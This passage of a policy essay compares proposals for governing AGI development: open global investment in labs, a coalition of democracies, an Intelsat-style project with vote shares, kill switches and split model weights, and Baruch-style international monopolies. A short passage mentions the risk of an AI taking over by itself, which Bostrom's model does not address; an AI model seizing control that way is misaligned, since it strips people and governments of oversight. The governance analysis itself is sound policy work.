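| Concentration of power | Low | Very low | High | High | Medium |
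| Effect on international conflict | Reduces it | Reduces it | Increases it | Reduces it | Reduces it |
| Adaptability | High | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Time to set up | Months | Months | Years | Years | Years |
| New rules and laws needed | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Difficulty of protecting secrets | Medium | Medium | Low | High | High |
| Discourages other projects | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium |
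| Increased risk of government seizure | No | No | Yes | Yes | Hard to say |
| Ability to enforce safety standards | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Who taxes the profits | Host government | Host government | Not applicable | Not applicable | Participating governments |

Some of these ratings are generous to open investment. It is odd to rate its concentration of power as low and that of a project run by all governments as high, when a single company whose government had helped it eliminate its competitors would hold a great deal of power, whoever owned the shares. Bostrom claims only that his model may make extreme concentrations of power less likely than a Manhattan Project would, because both the company and the government would have to agree before anything went ahead.

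Bostrom's main worries about a CERN for AI are secrecy and speed. Its staff would come from all over the world, some perhaps with diplomatic protection, and CERN's physicists have never had to guard anything as dangerous as the weights of an AGI. He accepts that governments might see an Intelsat for AI as more legitimate than a foreign corporation, and that it would shield their share of the profits from American taxes. None of these governance models would stop rival projects by itself. That would take an agreement among all the capable countries, and countries willing to sign one might also be willing to let a single company lead.

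Bostrom thinks the case for his model is strongest if AGI arrives soon. Stock exchanges, corporate law and property rights already exist, private investors can supply the money, and the labs' leaders could keep their jobs. International institutions may need years or decades to develop. He notes that a 2024 UN report on AI governance proposed only modest first steps, including a scientific panel and programs to build countries' expertise.

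Within months, governments and companies could set up little more than the present arrangement with a wider group of shareholders. A law against nationalization would have to pass Congress, and kill switches would require agreements with several countries. If AGI came very soon, foreigners would probably own shares without most of the protections that are supposed to make the shares worth having.

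### What one percent would buy

Suppose a foreign pension fund buys one percent of Anthropic for about $15 billion. Years later, the company makes a hypothetical profit of $1 trillion a year and pays out everything left after tax. The US government takes 21 percent, or $210 billion. The fund receives one percent of the remaining $790 billion, or $7.9 billion a year, before any tax on dividends. If the buyer were instead a country with five million people, that would be almost $1,600 per person each year. The US government, which owns no shares, would collect about 27 times as much as either buyer.

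The buyer might have to wait a long time for this money. The Irish Times expects the company to burn billions of dollars in its first years on the stock market (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026). Until the company pays dividends, the fund can profit only by selling its shares.

Under Anthropic's share structure, ordinary shares amounting to one percent of the company would carry only about half a percent of the general vote, and no vote on the directors the trust elects.

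Bostrom illustrates his share classes with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. A company with 900 Class A shares, 90 Class B shares and 10 Class C shares would have 11,800 votes in all. Ten shares of any class would be one percent of the company, but they would carry 10 votes in Class A, 100 in Class B and 10,000 in Class C.

| Ten shares of | Share of profits | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Class A | 1% | 0.08% |
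| Class B | 1% | 0.8% |
| Class C | 1% | 85% |

A foreign shareholder of any class would have no say over the host government. If the Commerce Department repeated its June export controls, the small state could lose access to the company's best models despite being a part owner. It could complain to Washington or restrict the company's business at home, though its market might be too small for this to matter. Bostrom adds that a country where the company has data centers could seize them as a last resort.

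### Ownership follows wealth

Ownership under open global investment would be unequal, because people need money to buy shares and the richest 1 percent own almost half of the world's wealth. Bostrom replies that ownership of a national project would be even more unequal. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 if one person has everything. It is about 0.89 for the world's wealth and perhaps 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide. If Americans, who are 4.2 percent of the world's population, owned equal shares of a US project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96.

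Open investment would include more countries than the national project, but it could also give the very rich a larger share. If ownership of the company followed ownership of wealth, the richest 1 percent of the world's population would own almost half of it. In the national project, all Americans would have equal stakes, so no group that small could own more than about 24 percent. Unequal voting rights would make control of the company more concentrated than its profits.

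Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organizations could buy shares for people who can't afford them, and he expects taxes to spread some of the gains. But one percent of Anthropic would cost $15 billion, which is more than the governments of many poor countries spend in a year.

The computer scientist Wei Dai objects to rewarding the founders and early investors, who Dai thinks have made a catastrophe more likely. Dai turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, partly to avoid endorsing another AI lab. Bostrom thinks it would be wrong to confiscate money from people who followed the existing rules. He would accept higher taxes on enormous gains, such as an extra 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, but he thinks rates close to 100 percent would amount to expropriation.

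### The pressure for returns

Shareholders may push a company to release models before they are safe. A critic in the discussion of the paper argues that corporate law exists to regulate economic competition and can't make a board answer to all of humanity. Bostrom replies that directors already have considerable freedom to put other goals ahead of immediate profit, and that a public benefit corporation gives them more. He also expects shareholders to care about more than dividends, since AGI would affect the rest of their lives. That expectation is plausible for a catastrophe that would kill the shareholders, but less so for harm that falls mainly on other people.

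A company can resist impatient investors by giving them few votes, and Popular AI suggests that Anthropic's structure could protect its long-term research in this way. But foreign shareholders would then have little of the influence over the company that Bostrom wants shares to give them. Even investors without votes can refuse to put in more money. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* predicts that the two labs will collapse if the market decides they can't produce growing returns, however useful their products are.

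### Whether the host government would keep its word

Bostrom supports relying on property rights by citing promises that the United States broke to other governments. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 that their countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended this cooperation in 1946, and Britain had to develop its own bomb at great expense. Even when a treaty has been ratified, American courts will follow a later act of Congress that conflicts with it. Shareholders have better protection, because even foreigners can sue for the compensation that the Constitution guarantees when the government takes property.

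He admits that this protection has failed before, as when Japanese Americans lost property during their internment in the Second World War. One commenter argued that foreign governments could no longer trust any American guarantee because of Trump. Bostrom called this an overstatement, since investors were still buying 30-year US government bonds at yields that were not especially high. The commenter replied that many buyers, themselves included, buy American assets because they can't afford to miss the gains, not because they trust the country.

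Bond prices are poor evidence on this point. The United States pays its debts partly because it will need to borrow again, but a government that expected to gain a decisive AI lead might no longer care what lenders thought. It also wouldn't have to seize the company to hurt foreign shareholders. Export controls can take away much of their benefit, and American courts rarely order compensation for that kind of regulation. Bostrom notes that US security reviews can limit foreigners' voting rights and access to information.

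### When shares stop giving power

Shareholders can collect profits only if someone can make the company pay. A company with a decisive AI lead might be able to ignore the courts, and so might a government that controlled it. Bostrom's main safeguard is that the company and the host government could each veto a dangerous project, whereas a government-run Manhattan Project for AI would need only the government's approval. The two vetoes would not help if the chief executive and the president both wanted the project to go ahead.

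Bostrom concedes that his model doesn't specifically prevent an AI from taking over by itself, and he considers this a problem for every governance model. A member of the technical governance team at the research institute MIRI disagreed, arguing that MIRI's proposed halt to AI development would keep such an AI from existing. Bostrom accepts that people who want to stop AGI completely should not choose his model, but he thinks a shutdown is less likely than success in making AI safe.

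Bostrom intends open investment only for the period before full superintelligence, after which AI advisers might help people design something better. Critics fear that the owners would by then be powerful enough to block any change. Bostrom also considers a future so rich that even a tiny share would satisfy most needs. If one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies, a gift of 0.1 percent could provide everyone alive with ten solar systems. But he doubts that this prospect would reassure governments in advance. Many people also want status or power relative to others, which abundance can't give to everyone.

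Bostrom therefore doesn't expect owning shares to persuade China to abandon its own AI projects now, though it might make China race a little less. He can imagine rivals giving up the race if an American company were so far ahead that competing was obviously futile and only left less time for safety work. Those rivals would then be relying on their shares when they had the least power to make the company or the US government honor them.

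## A coalition of democracies

A coalition of democracies would give at least some foreign governments a vote on what the US government lets an American lab do or, failing that, leverage over the lab's supply of chips. A foreign government that only owns shares in the lab can collect dividends but has no such vote. Proposals range from common rules for each country's own AI companies to one jointly owned project.

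### Amodei's entente

Dario Amodei sketched such a coalition in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favor democracy or peace by itself, and he expects it to improve propaganda and surveillance, which autocrats depend on. He therefore proposes an "entente strategy", named after a then-forthcoming RAND paper. Democracies would secure their supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries.

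The coalition would turn this lead into military superiority and offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries accepted, the remaining adversaries would become isolated. Amodei hopes they would eventually take the same offer rather than face a superior opponent. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

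He doesn't specify who would own or direct the AI. One American lab could hold the decisive lead, and the other democracies would have no more control over it than they have today. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) urges the United States to work very hard with its allies to secure a democratic advantage, but it doesn't specify who would own or direct the AI either. Eric Schmidt co-wrote the paper, and a month later his think tank asked for an American crash program.

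The physicist Max Tegmark called the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. He argued that if nobody knows how to control an AGI, it hardly matters that the countries racing to build it are democracies. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also warns against an all-out race and favors making the AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks on it. Current Affairs objected to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, since the military that Amodei would strengthen had just invaded another country. Amodei partly shares this worry. According to The Decoder, he argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

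By September Amodei no longer wanted anyone to scale quickly, but he kept the strategy's chip policy. Anthropic argued in 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Export controls can support either a race or a slowdown, depending on how the coalition uses the extra months they provide.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, is more specific about what members would owe one another. They would make three commitments:

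- to hold their own frontier developers to common safety standards;
- to share the benefits of AI, especially with countries that would otherwise get little;
- to keep nonmembers from building, buying or stealing high-risk models.

Members would have a reason to keep the agreement because a member that broke the rules could lose access to the chip supply chain. The United States and its allies contribute more than 90 percent of that chain's value. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC made about 90 percent of advanced AI chips when O'Keefe wrote. O'Keefe doubts that governments would let an international body regulate their AI industries directly, so members would negotiate standards, write them into their own laws, and accept inspections by experts and by one another.

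Under this arrangement, the coalition would supervise a leading company without replacing it. But the company's own government would do most of the enforcing, and O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient with their national champions, or build frontier AI themselves and be even less willing to restrain it. Sharing benefits is also difficult, because a country that received chips and model weights could leave the agreement and keep them, whereas the coalition could cut off access to a model that ran in someone else's data center.

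O'Keefe also warned that the plan would be much weaker if China was not a member and learned to make its own chips. Meituan has since trained a model entirely on Chinese chips, but Chinese labs are still short of computing power, so the allies have lost only some of their leverage. O'Keefe left open whether membership should be limited to democracies, and Washington doesn't seem to insist on that limit. According to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026), Israel and Qatar, a monarchy, joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other in January.

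### How Intelsat worked

The most detailed plan for a jointly owned AGI project borrows from Intelsat, the satellite consortium. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and the philosopher William MacAskill, recounts Intelsat's history. In 1962 Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a satellite system with other countries. The United States could have built it alone, because Europe had no comparable technology and investors wanted more COMSAT shares than there were to buy. But the government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and it feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a network serving only rich countries.

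The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat in 1964. Votes depended on how much each country was expected to use the satellite system, which the negotiators estimated from telephone traffic. The United States started with 60.1 percent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5 percent. On 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent. For some of these, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan had exactly 8.5 percent between them, so Europe alone could delay these decisions but not block them. In practice, the members agreed unanimously on most things. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon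 landing.

The allies put up with American control partly because it was temporary. Everyone expected the American technical lead to shrink, and the interim agreements provided for renegotiation. The new terms took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 percent and ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after the Cold War had ended and cables and rival satellites had taken much of its business.

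With AGI, the second half of this bargain could fail. A country that gained a decisive lead during the interim period would be stronger by the time of the renegotiation and would have little reason to give anything up. AGI would also matter much more to armed forces than satellites did, and American arms export rules made it hard even for Intelsat to get technical information about military systems. However, the United States needs Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories to build AI, which gives the allies leverage they lacked when it could build satellites without their technology.

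### The terms of an Intelsat for AGI

In January 2026 Forethought published MacAskill's *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, which comes with a draft treaty. MacAskill (2026) describes the details as almost certainly wrong and offers them so that people have something definite to criticize. The project would have nine founding members. Five are the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making chips. Taiwan is essential too, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founders to make China more likely to join later.

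The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries "in good standing", meaning those that don't attack members or train frontier models without permission, with half divided equally among them and half by population. Later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, which would help pay for successive training runs.

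Members would stop training frontier models on their own. The draft treaty sets the limit at 10<sup>27</sup> computing operations. To exceed it, a developer would need the project's approval and would have to show that its model couldn't do much of the work of AI research. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI and later superintelligence. Countries outside the project but in good standing would get cheap, restricted access to models and a promise that members won't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would be shut out of all AI-related trade.

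MacAskill wants training runs 3 or 10 times as large as they would otherwise be, so that the project is far enough ahead to stop and start when it chooses. He accepts that AGI would then arrive sooner, because he would rather have extra time later, when AI systems can do much of the safety research, than now. People who want AI to slow down today will dislike this, and it helps only if the project does stop.

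He has also become less sure that such a project is a good idea at all. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly mild, and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Both would make a monopoly less necessary.

### Working out the votes

Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. Major decisions include choosing the contractor, limiting the AI's values (for instance, by requiring that it not be loyal to one country or person), releasing models, and amending the treaty.

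For a major decision, the United States would need about 14.7 more percentage points. The other founders have 15, so all nine together reach 67 percent and just clear the threshold, even if everyone else is opposed. If one founder of average size refuses, the United States has to find votes elsewhere. All the other members together have 48 percent, so they could block the United States on the largest questions but could never pass anything it opposes.

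A second obstacle is that any four founders could block a major decision. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could therefore block one without support from any other founder.

A gap in the rules could remove the first obstacle. Companies can own shares but can't vote, and the plan doesn't specify whether their shares still count toward the total. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would be 52 out of 77, or 67.5 percent. The 10 percent for countries in good standing might not carry votes either, since the draft treaty mentions influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership.

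| Whose shares count | United States | Other founders | Countries in good standing | Later members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 52% | 15% | 10% | 23% |
| Everyone's except those of companies, which own the 23% | 67.5% | 19.5% | 13% | None |
| Only the founders' | 77.6% | 22.4% | None | None |

In the second and third cases, the United States has two-thirds by itself, and the founder count is the only check left. Companies would need only 22 of the 23 percent for this. The United States could also reach two-thirds on the first day, before later members have bought anything.

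The draft treaty makes this problem worse because it mentions the two-thirds vote but not the founder count. Read literally, it would let the United States amend the treaty alone if the shares were recounted in this way. This looks like a drafting slip and would be easy to fix. Intelsat's rule was safer because it required the American votes plus 12.5 percent, so at least one other member had to agree however large the American share was.

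### Kill switches and split weights

MacAskill's main fear is that the United States will take over the project's data centers once it has AGI, and votes would not restrain it if it decided to ignore them. To guard against this, he would put half of the computing power in the other founding countries and give the leaders of all nine founding countries a kill switch. He concedes that the United States might not accept this. In a milder version, which he credits to Lukas Finnveden, each founding country would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own.

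The founders would also encrypt the model weights, split them into parts and agree that at least six of the nine must cooperate to unlock them. MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method from cryptography. In its simplest form, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder knows a different point elsewhere on the line. Two holders can draw the line and find the secret, but one point alone reveals nothing because infinitely many lines pass through it. If six holders are required, the line is replaced by a curve that takes six points to determine.

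This protects the weights well in storage. Suppose a spy agency has a 5 percent chance of stealing any one founder's part, and the attempts are independent. Its chance of getting at least six parts is about one in a million. But a computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model. If working copies ran in all nine countries, each with the same 5 percent risk, the chance of at least one being stolen would be 37 percent. The project could reduce this risk by using fewer sites, but then fewer allies would have data centers of their own.

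Under the scheme, six of the other eight founders could also unlock the weights without the United States. With half of the computing power on their territory, they could keep running the model. That is probably a better deterrent than a kill switch, because it would leave the allies with a working AI instead of nothing, but it would be hard to persuade American officials to accept it.

### If the project became a world government

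Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), also by MacAskill and Hadshar, gives the deeper reason for wanting several governments in charge. The project that builds the first AGI decides whom that AGI obeys. If a large intelligence explosion follows, the project would in effect be a world government, whatever its founders had intended, because it could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone from building a rival. It might give power back, but that would be its own choice.

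MacAskill and Hadshar argue that anyone who takes this possibility seriously should prefer a government-led project, because corporate boards were never meant to exercise political power. Several governments are better than one, since the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. The arrangement should be explicitly temporary, because people will be able to design a better one with the help of advanced AI. Each country's votes should be fixed in advance so that no country can outvote the others by multiplying its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

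The case for a coalition of democracies over one that includes all countries is partly practical, since the United States wouldn't give up that much power. Another argument is that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only about one more. A third is based on a survey in 24 countries, in which 64 percent of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

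Counting orders of magnitude makes the exclusion of billions of people look negligible, and few of those people would accept it as a measure of fairness. It does show why MacAskill and Hadshar care more about avoiding a dictator than about adding members. The survey is a reason to choose members carefully, though the 31 percent figure is hardly reassuring either.

Their argument also implies that a coalition could be harder for outsiders to restrain than a single nation. Other countries could restrain a single leading nation by threatening war or withholding the parts it needs for chips, but a coalition that included the entire chip supply chain would have more military power and fewer opponents. Restraint would then have to come almost entirely from checks inside the coalition. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that this scenario counts in favor of a multilateral project, not that such a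 project is best all things considered. Hadshar also co-wrote the analysis that found centralization probably bad overall.

### An alliance that Washington runs

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, expects the allies to get much less. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), he proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI and chip companies. He models it on the F-35 fighter program, in which Lockheed Martin led the work, companies from several countries supplied parts, and countries that paid more got more technology and earlier deliveries. He points out that the F-35 also became notorious for delays and overspending.

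The partnership would start with a pilot project that buys the next generation of chips in advance and trains one frontier model. If the pilot went well, the partnership would scale up with each generation. Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and eventually perhaps only to it. Private labs could keep working, but they would have to join or settle for smaller models.

Belfield ranks this plan against a private and a national project, with 1 as the best.

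| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to provoke racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The rankings are his own judgments, and he doesn't expect them to settle the debate. The allied project ranks first in five of the seven rows but last in feasibility, which is a serious problem because its other strengths don't matter if it never exists.

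He thinks the US government would make the decisions without a vote by the allies, who would hear about them and could object or leave. He still expects this to produce better decisions than a secret national project would, because someone would have to present evidence to partners who could leave. It would also be hard to plan a surprise attack in secret with half a dozen governments and several companies involved, so China would have less reason to fear one.

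Most of this depends on the allies' threat to leave, which would weaken over time. If the Netherlands or Japan withdrew early on, the project could lose chips it needs. Belfield would put the data centers in the United States, under American security, so allies that left after the project had AGI would leave without it. They would be in roughly the position of Britain in 1946, when Congress ended cooperation on atomic energy.

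### Why Washington would agree

MacAskill lists several benefits for the United States, including sharing the cost, recruiting foreign researchers, and getting priority access to chips. Some of the best American researchers might also be more willing to join an international project, and accept its security rules, than to work for their own government alone.

Cost is now a weaker argument for a coalition. MacAskill and Belfield both expected training to become so expensive that even the largest companies would struggle to pay for it. Private investors are still paying, so American AI developers don't currently need funding from taxpayers in other democracies, such as the Netherlands or Canada.

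The allies could also apply pressure by refusing to sell chipmaking equipment, selling it to China instead, closing their markets to American AI or forbidding their citizens to work on it. They could build a competitor, as France, Germany, Spain and Britain did with Airbus to avoid depending on Boeing. Belfield imagines a joint project with Dutch and East Asian chips, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. He thinks it would struggle, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China.

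MacAskill admits that these threats sound far-fetched today, but argues that governments would behave very differently if they believed that AGI was close and that missing out could leave them powerless. He adds that the threats wouldn't need to be very credible because the allies would be asking for little, since the United States would keep most of the control.

An American president who also expected an intelligence explosion would be willing to offer more for allied help, but would see more to gain by keeping the result for the United States. Withholding ASML's machines would slow the construction of new chip factories but would not affect the chips already in American data centers. If those chips were enough for an intelligence explosion, the allies would have used their strongest leverage too late. MacAskill suggests that the allies form a bloc before negotiating, as the Europeans did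 over Intelsat. They would therefore have to form it well before anyone was sure that AGI was near.

They would also have to trust an American policy that can change with each election. In its last days, the Biden administration published a rule that divided the world into three groups for sales of advanced chips, with almost no restrictions on a small set of close allies. The next administration signaled within months that it would repeal the rule before it took effect, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

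### Slowness and leaks

Intelsat's interim agreements were signed two years after the act of Congress. Forethought considers that quick, but two years is a long time in AI. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. An AGI project would have to settle harder questions than Intelsat did, and the allies could hold out for better terms because they have more leverage than Europe had in 1964.

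Once the project was running, American control of ordinary decisions would keep it from stalling on routine matters. Major decisions would be slower. Releasing a model would need broad agreement, so the members would tend to err on the side of caution. But stopping a training run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could presumably continue one over the objections of all its partners, unless somebody used a kill switch.

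More members also mean more people who could leak secrets. The atomic spy Klaus Fuchs was a British citizen, and Belfield writes that discussions of allied projects keep returning to his case. Several of the other atomic spies were Americans, though, and the Five Eyes countries have shared very sensitive intelligence for decades, which suggests that a small group could keep most secrets. There is less reason to expect this of a project open to any country that buys shares, which is presumably why Forethought considers giving only the founders full access to the technology.

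### Everyone else, including China

The nine founding countries have about 9 percent of the world's population. MacAskill calls the arrangement unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. If the project made a profit of $1 trillion a year and paid all of it out, the American share would be $520 billion, or about $1,500 per American. The 10 percent for countries that the members judge to be in good standing would be worth less than $15 for each person outside the founding countries.

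The promise not to violate anyone's sovereignty would probably matter more to other governments than the money. They would have no way to enforce that promise against a project with a decisive lead. They might still get better terms than they would from a purely American project, which needn't promise them anything.

China is the hardest case. Belfield would keep it out because of the risk of espionage, while MacAskill would invite it to buy shares as an ordinary member. Suppose China bought the whole 23 percent, every other country in good standing voted with it, and all their shares counted. They would have 33 percent of the votes, and the founders could still pass anything they agreed on. China would have to give up independent frontier training in return for a minority share of the profits, and it would have no veto.

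A country that had fallen hopelessly behind might take that deal, much as Amodei hoped the last adversaries of his entente would, but China is only months behind. Beijing dismissed his September essay, which called for both restraint and tighter chip controls, as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Lorenzo Falcucci, a policy adviser, thinks Amodei's framing of China may put off Western allies too. In a letter to Singapore's *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), he cites a study which found that describing adversaries in negative terms makes the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats. He would rather stress what every country stands to lose.

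If China refused, the coalition would be racing it, probably with a longer lead than the United States would have alone. The coalition could use that lead to slow down or to try to win. Chinese leaders couldn't be sure which it was doing, and a project that announces it will "eventually" build superintelligence would give them reason to assume it was trying to win. Belfield hopes the partners would share with China the evidence about their training runs that they would already have to produce for one another. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, would avoid the problem by having both countries back the same lab.

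## A body open to all countries

A joint US-China lab could end the race between the two countries, but it would leave out every other country. Some people would rather give the most dangerous AI work to an organization that any country could join. The closest precedent is from 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic energy, including the bomb, under an international authority.

### The Baruch Plan

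Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had picked as his negotiator, presented the offer to a new UN commission on June 14, 1946. In his speech, which is available as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would:

- own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten the world's security, such as making bomb material in dangerous quantities;
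- control the world's uranium and thorium;
- have the sole right to do research on atomic explosives;
- license and inspect safer work, such as small research reactors, which countries could do themselves.

Baruch based the plan on a report by a group of American consultants, who preferred ownership because they distrusted inspection. Making reactor fuel involves much of the same work as making a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess what each country intended. If only the authority could run dangerous plants, anyone else who ran one would be breaking the rules, whatever the reason. Inspectors would also have to keep up with the science, and the consultants doubted that good scientists would take a job that was mostly police work, according to a 1972 House of Representatives study on GovInfo. They wanted the authority to do its own research partly to attract them.

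Baruch added penalties, which the consultants had left out and thought unworkable. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto a punishment. The United States had supported the veto when countries negotiated the charter, because it didn't want the UN to send American troops to war without its consent. But Baruch wanted no veto for countries that broke the atomic agreement, because "the bomb does not wait upon debate". The consultants estimated that a country that seized one of the authority's plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to be a serious threat. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months.

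### Who gives up what first

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would first ban nuclear weapons and only then discuss enforcement, and the veto would stay, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office. The Americans would not give up their bombs until the controls worked, and they never set a date for doing so. In July, Truman wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm against it.

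| Order | Who takes the risk | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Controls first, then disarmament (American plan) | Soviet Union | It opens its territory and gives up its uranium, and the Americans keep their bombs |
| Ban first, then controls (Soviet plan) | United States | It destroys its bombs, and the Soviet Union blocks the controls, builds its own and still has the larger army |

Each government had good reason to refuse the other's proposed sequence of steps. The American plan included stages so that each side could stop if the other cheated, but some concessions can't be taken back. Soviet leaders saw Western ignorance of their country's weakness as an asset, which they would have lost as soon as inspectors could travel freely. The last few bombs are also the hardest to give up, because a small hidden stockpile gives a much greater advantage when nobody else has one.

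The Soviet Union also objected to international ownership, which Gromyko called "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and thought would let foreigners interfere in the Soviet economy. His colleague Andrei Vyshinsky said the authority would be an international trust dominated by the United States, which could always count on a majority of the votes, according to a record at the National Library of New Zealand. His concern about the votes had some basis, since the commission approved its first report by ten to none, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union vetoed the majority's plan in the Security Council in 1948 and tested its own bomb in 1949. The talks stopped that November.

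Better terms might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, didn't necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable, according to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents. Many American officials were no more enthusiastic. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the head of the Manhattan Project, General Leslie Groves, thought the Soviets would need another one or two decades to build a bomb, and the secretary of state saw the American monopoly on the bomb as a trump card. Zaidi and Dafoe, in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), conclude from this history that radical plans for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence, but that this support may be "tenuous and cynical".

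AI raises the same problem of who moves first. If American labs stopped first, Chinese labs could probably catch up within a year, while if Chinese labs stopped first, American labs might gain a decisive lead. Even if both stopped on the same day, the Americans would stay ahead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that rivals will never see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage.

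AI is harder to hand over than the bomb in one way, because inspectors can watch a country dismantle a bomb, but nobody can prove that a lab has deleted its last copy of a model. However, neither country has the kind of monopoly on frontier AI that the United States had on the bomb in 1946, so both have something similar to give up at the same time. They could start with large data centers, which are hard to hide, and leave the model weights for later.

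### The Multinational AGI Consortium

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a monopoly for AI much like the one Baruch proposed for atomic explosives. MAGIC would be the only organization in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computing power. They suggest a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a thousandth of the limit in MacAskill's draft treaty. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue outside the consortium.

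The United States and China could start MAGIC with a small group of other countries, but they would have to promise early that any country could join. All members would observe the ban on training outside MAGIC and share the benefits, but only a small, vetted group of researchers would see the most advanced work. MAGIC's computers would be in a single facility, cut off from the internet, in a neutral place such as Singapore. Its scientists would accept background checks, monitoring of their private lives, and contracts that barred them from similar work after they left.

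The researchers would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make versions that were provably safe. Once they had succeeded, they would slowly move on to stronger models. If they couldn't prove a model safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The first products would be scientific, such as new medicines, because a discovery costs almost nothing to share with one more country.

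To stop outside training, member governments would order cloud companies, which rent out computing power, to block any training run above the limit, and they would check that other members did the same. They would also keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to sell chips, chip designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Blocking runs through cloud companies would work less well for labs that own their data centers, since governments would have to inspect the buildings instead.

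The limit also depends on computing power remaining a good measure of how dangerous a model is. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that once required 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need about a thousandth as many after ten years. The limit would have to fall by the same factor, and governments would have far more computers to watch. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that the limit would have to fall and may eventually stop working. The consultants whose report Baruch started from also relied on a technical dividing line. They thought the authority could contaminate atomic fuel so that it would run a reactor but not make a bomb. Baruch told the UN commission that the public seemed to have overestimated this safeguard, and 25 years later nobody had shown that it worked in practice.

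The paper leaves political feasibility aside, which is a large omission. OpenAI and Anthropic alone are worth nearly $3 trillion, mostly because investors expect them to build the models that MAGIC would forbid. The paper also doesn't explain how members would vote, so it's unclear who would direct the world's only AGI project. Miotti and Wasil, in *Taking control* (2023), expect MAGIC to give the world democratic oversight of powerful AI. They would let world leaders and AI experts decide when development is safe, which could mean anything from a UN vote to a private meeting between two presidents.

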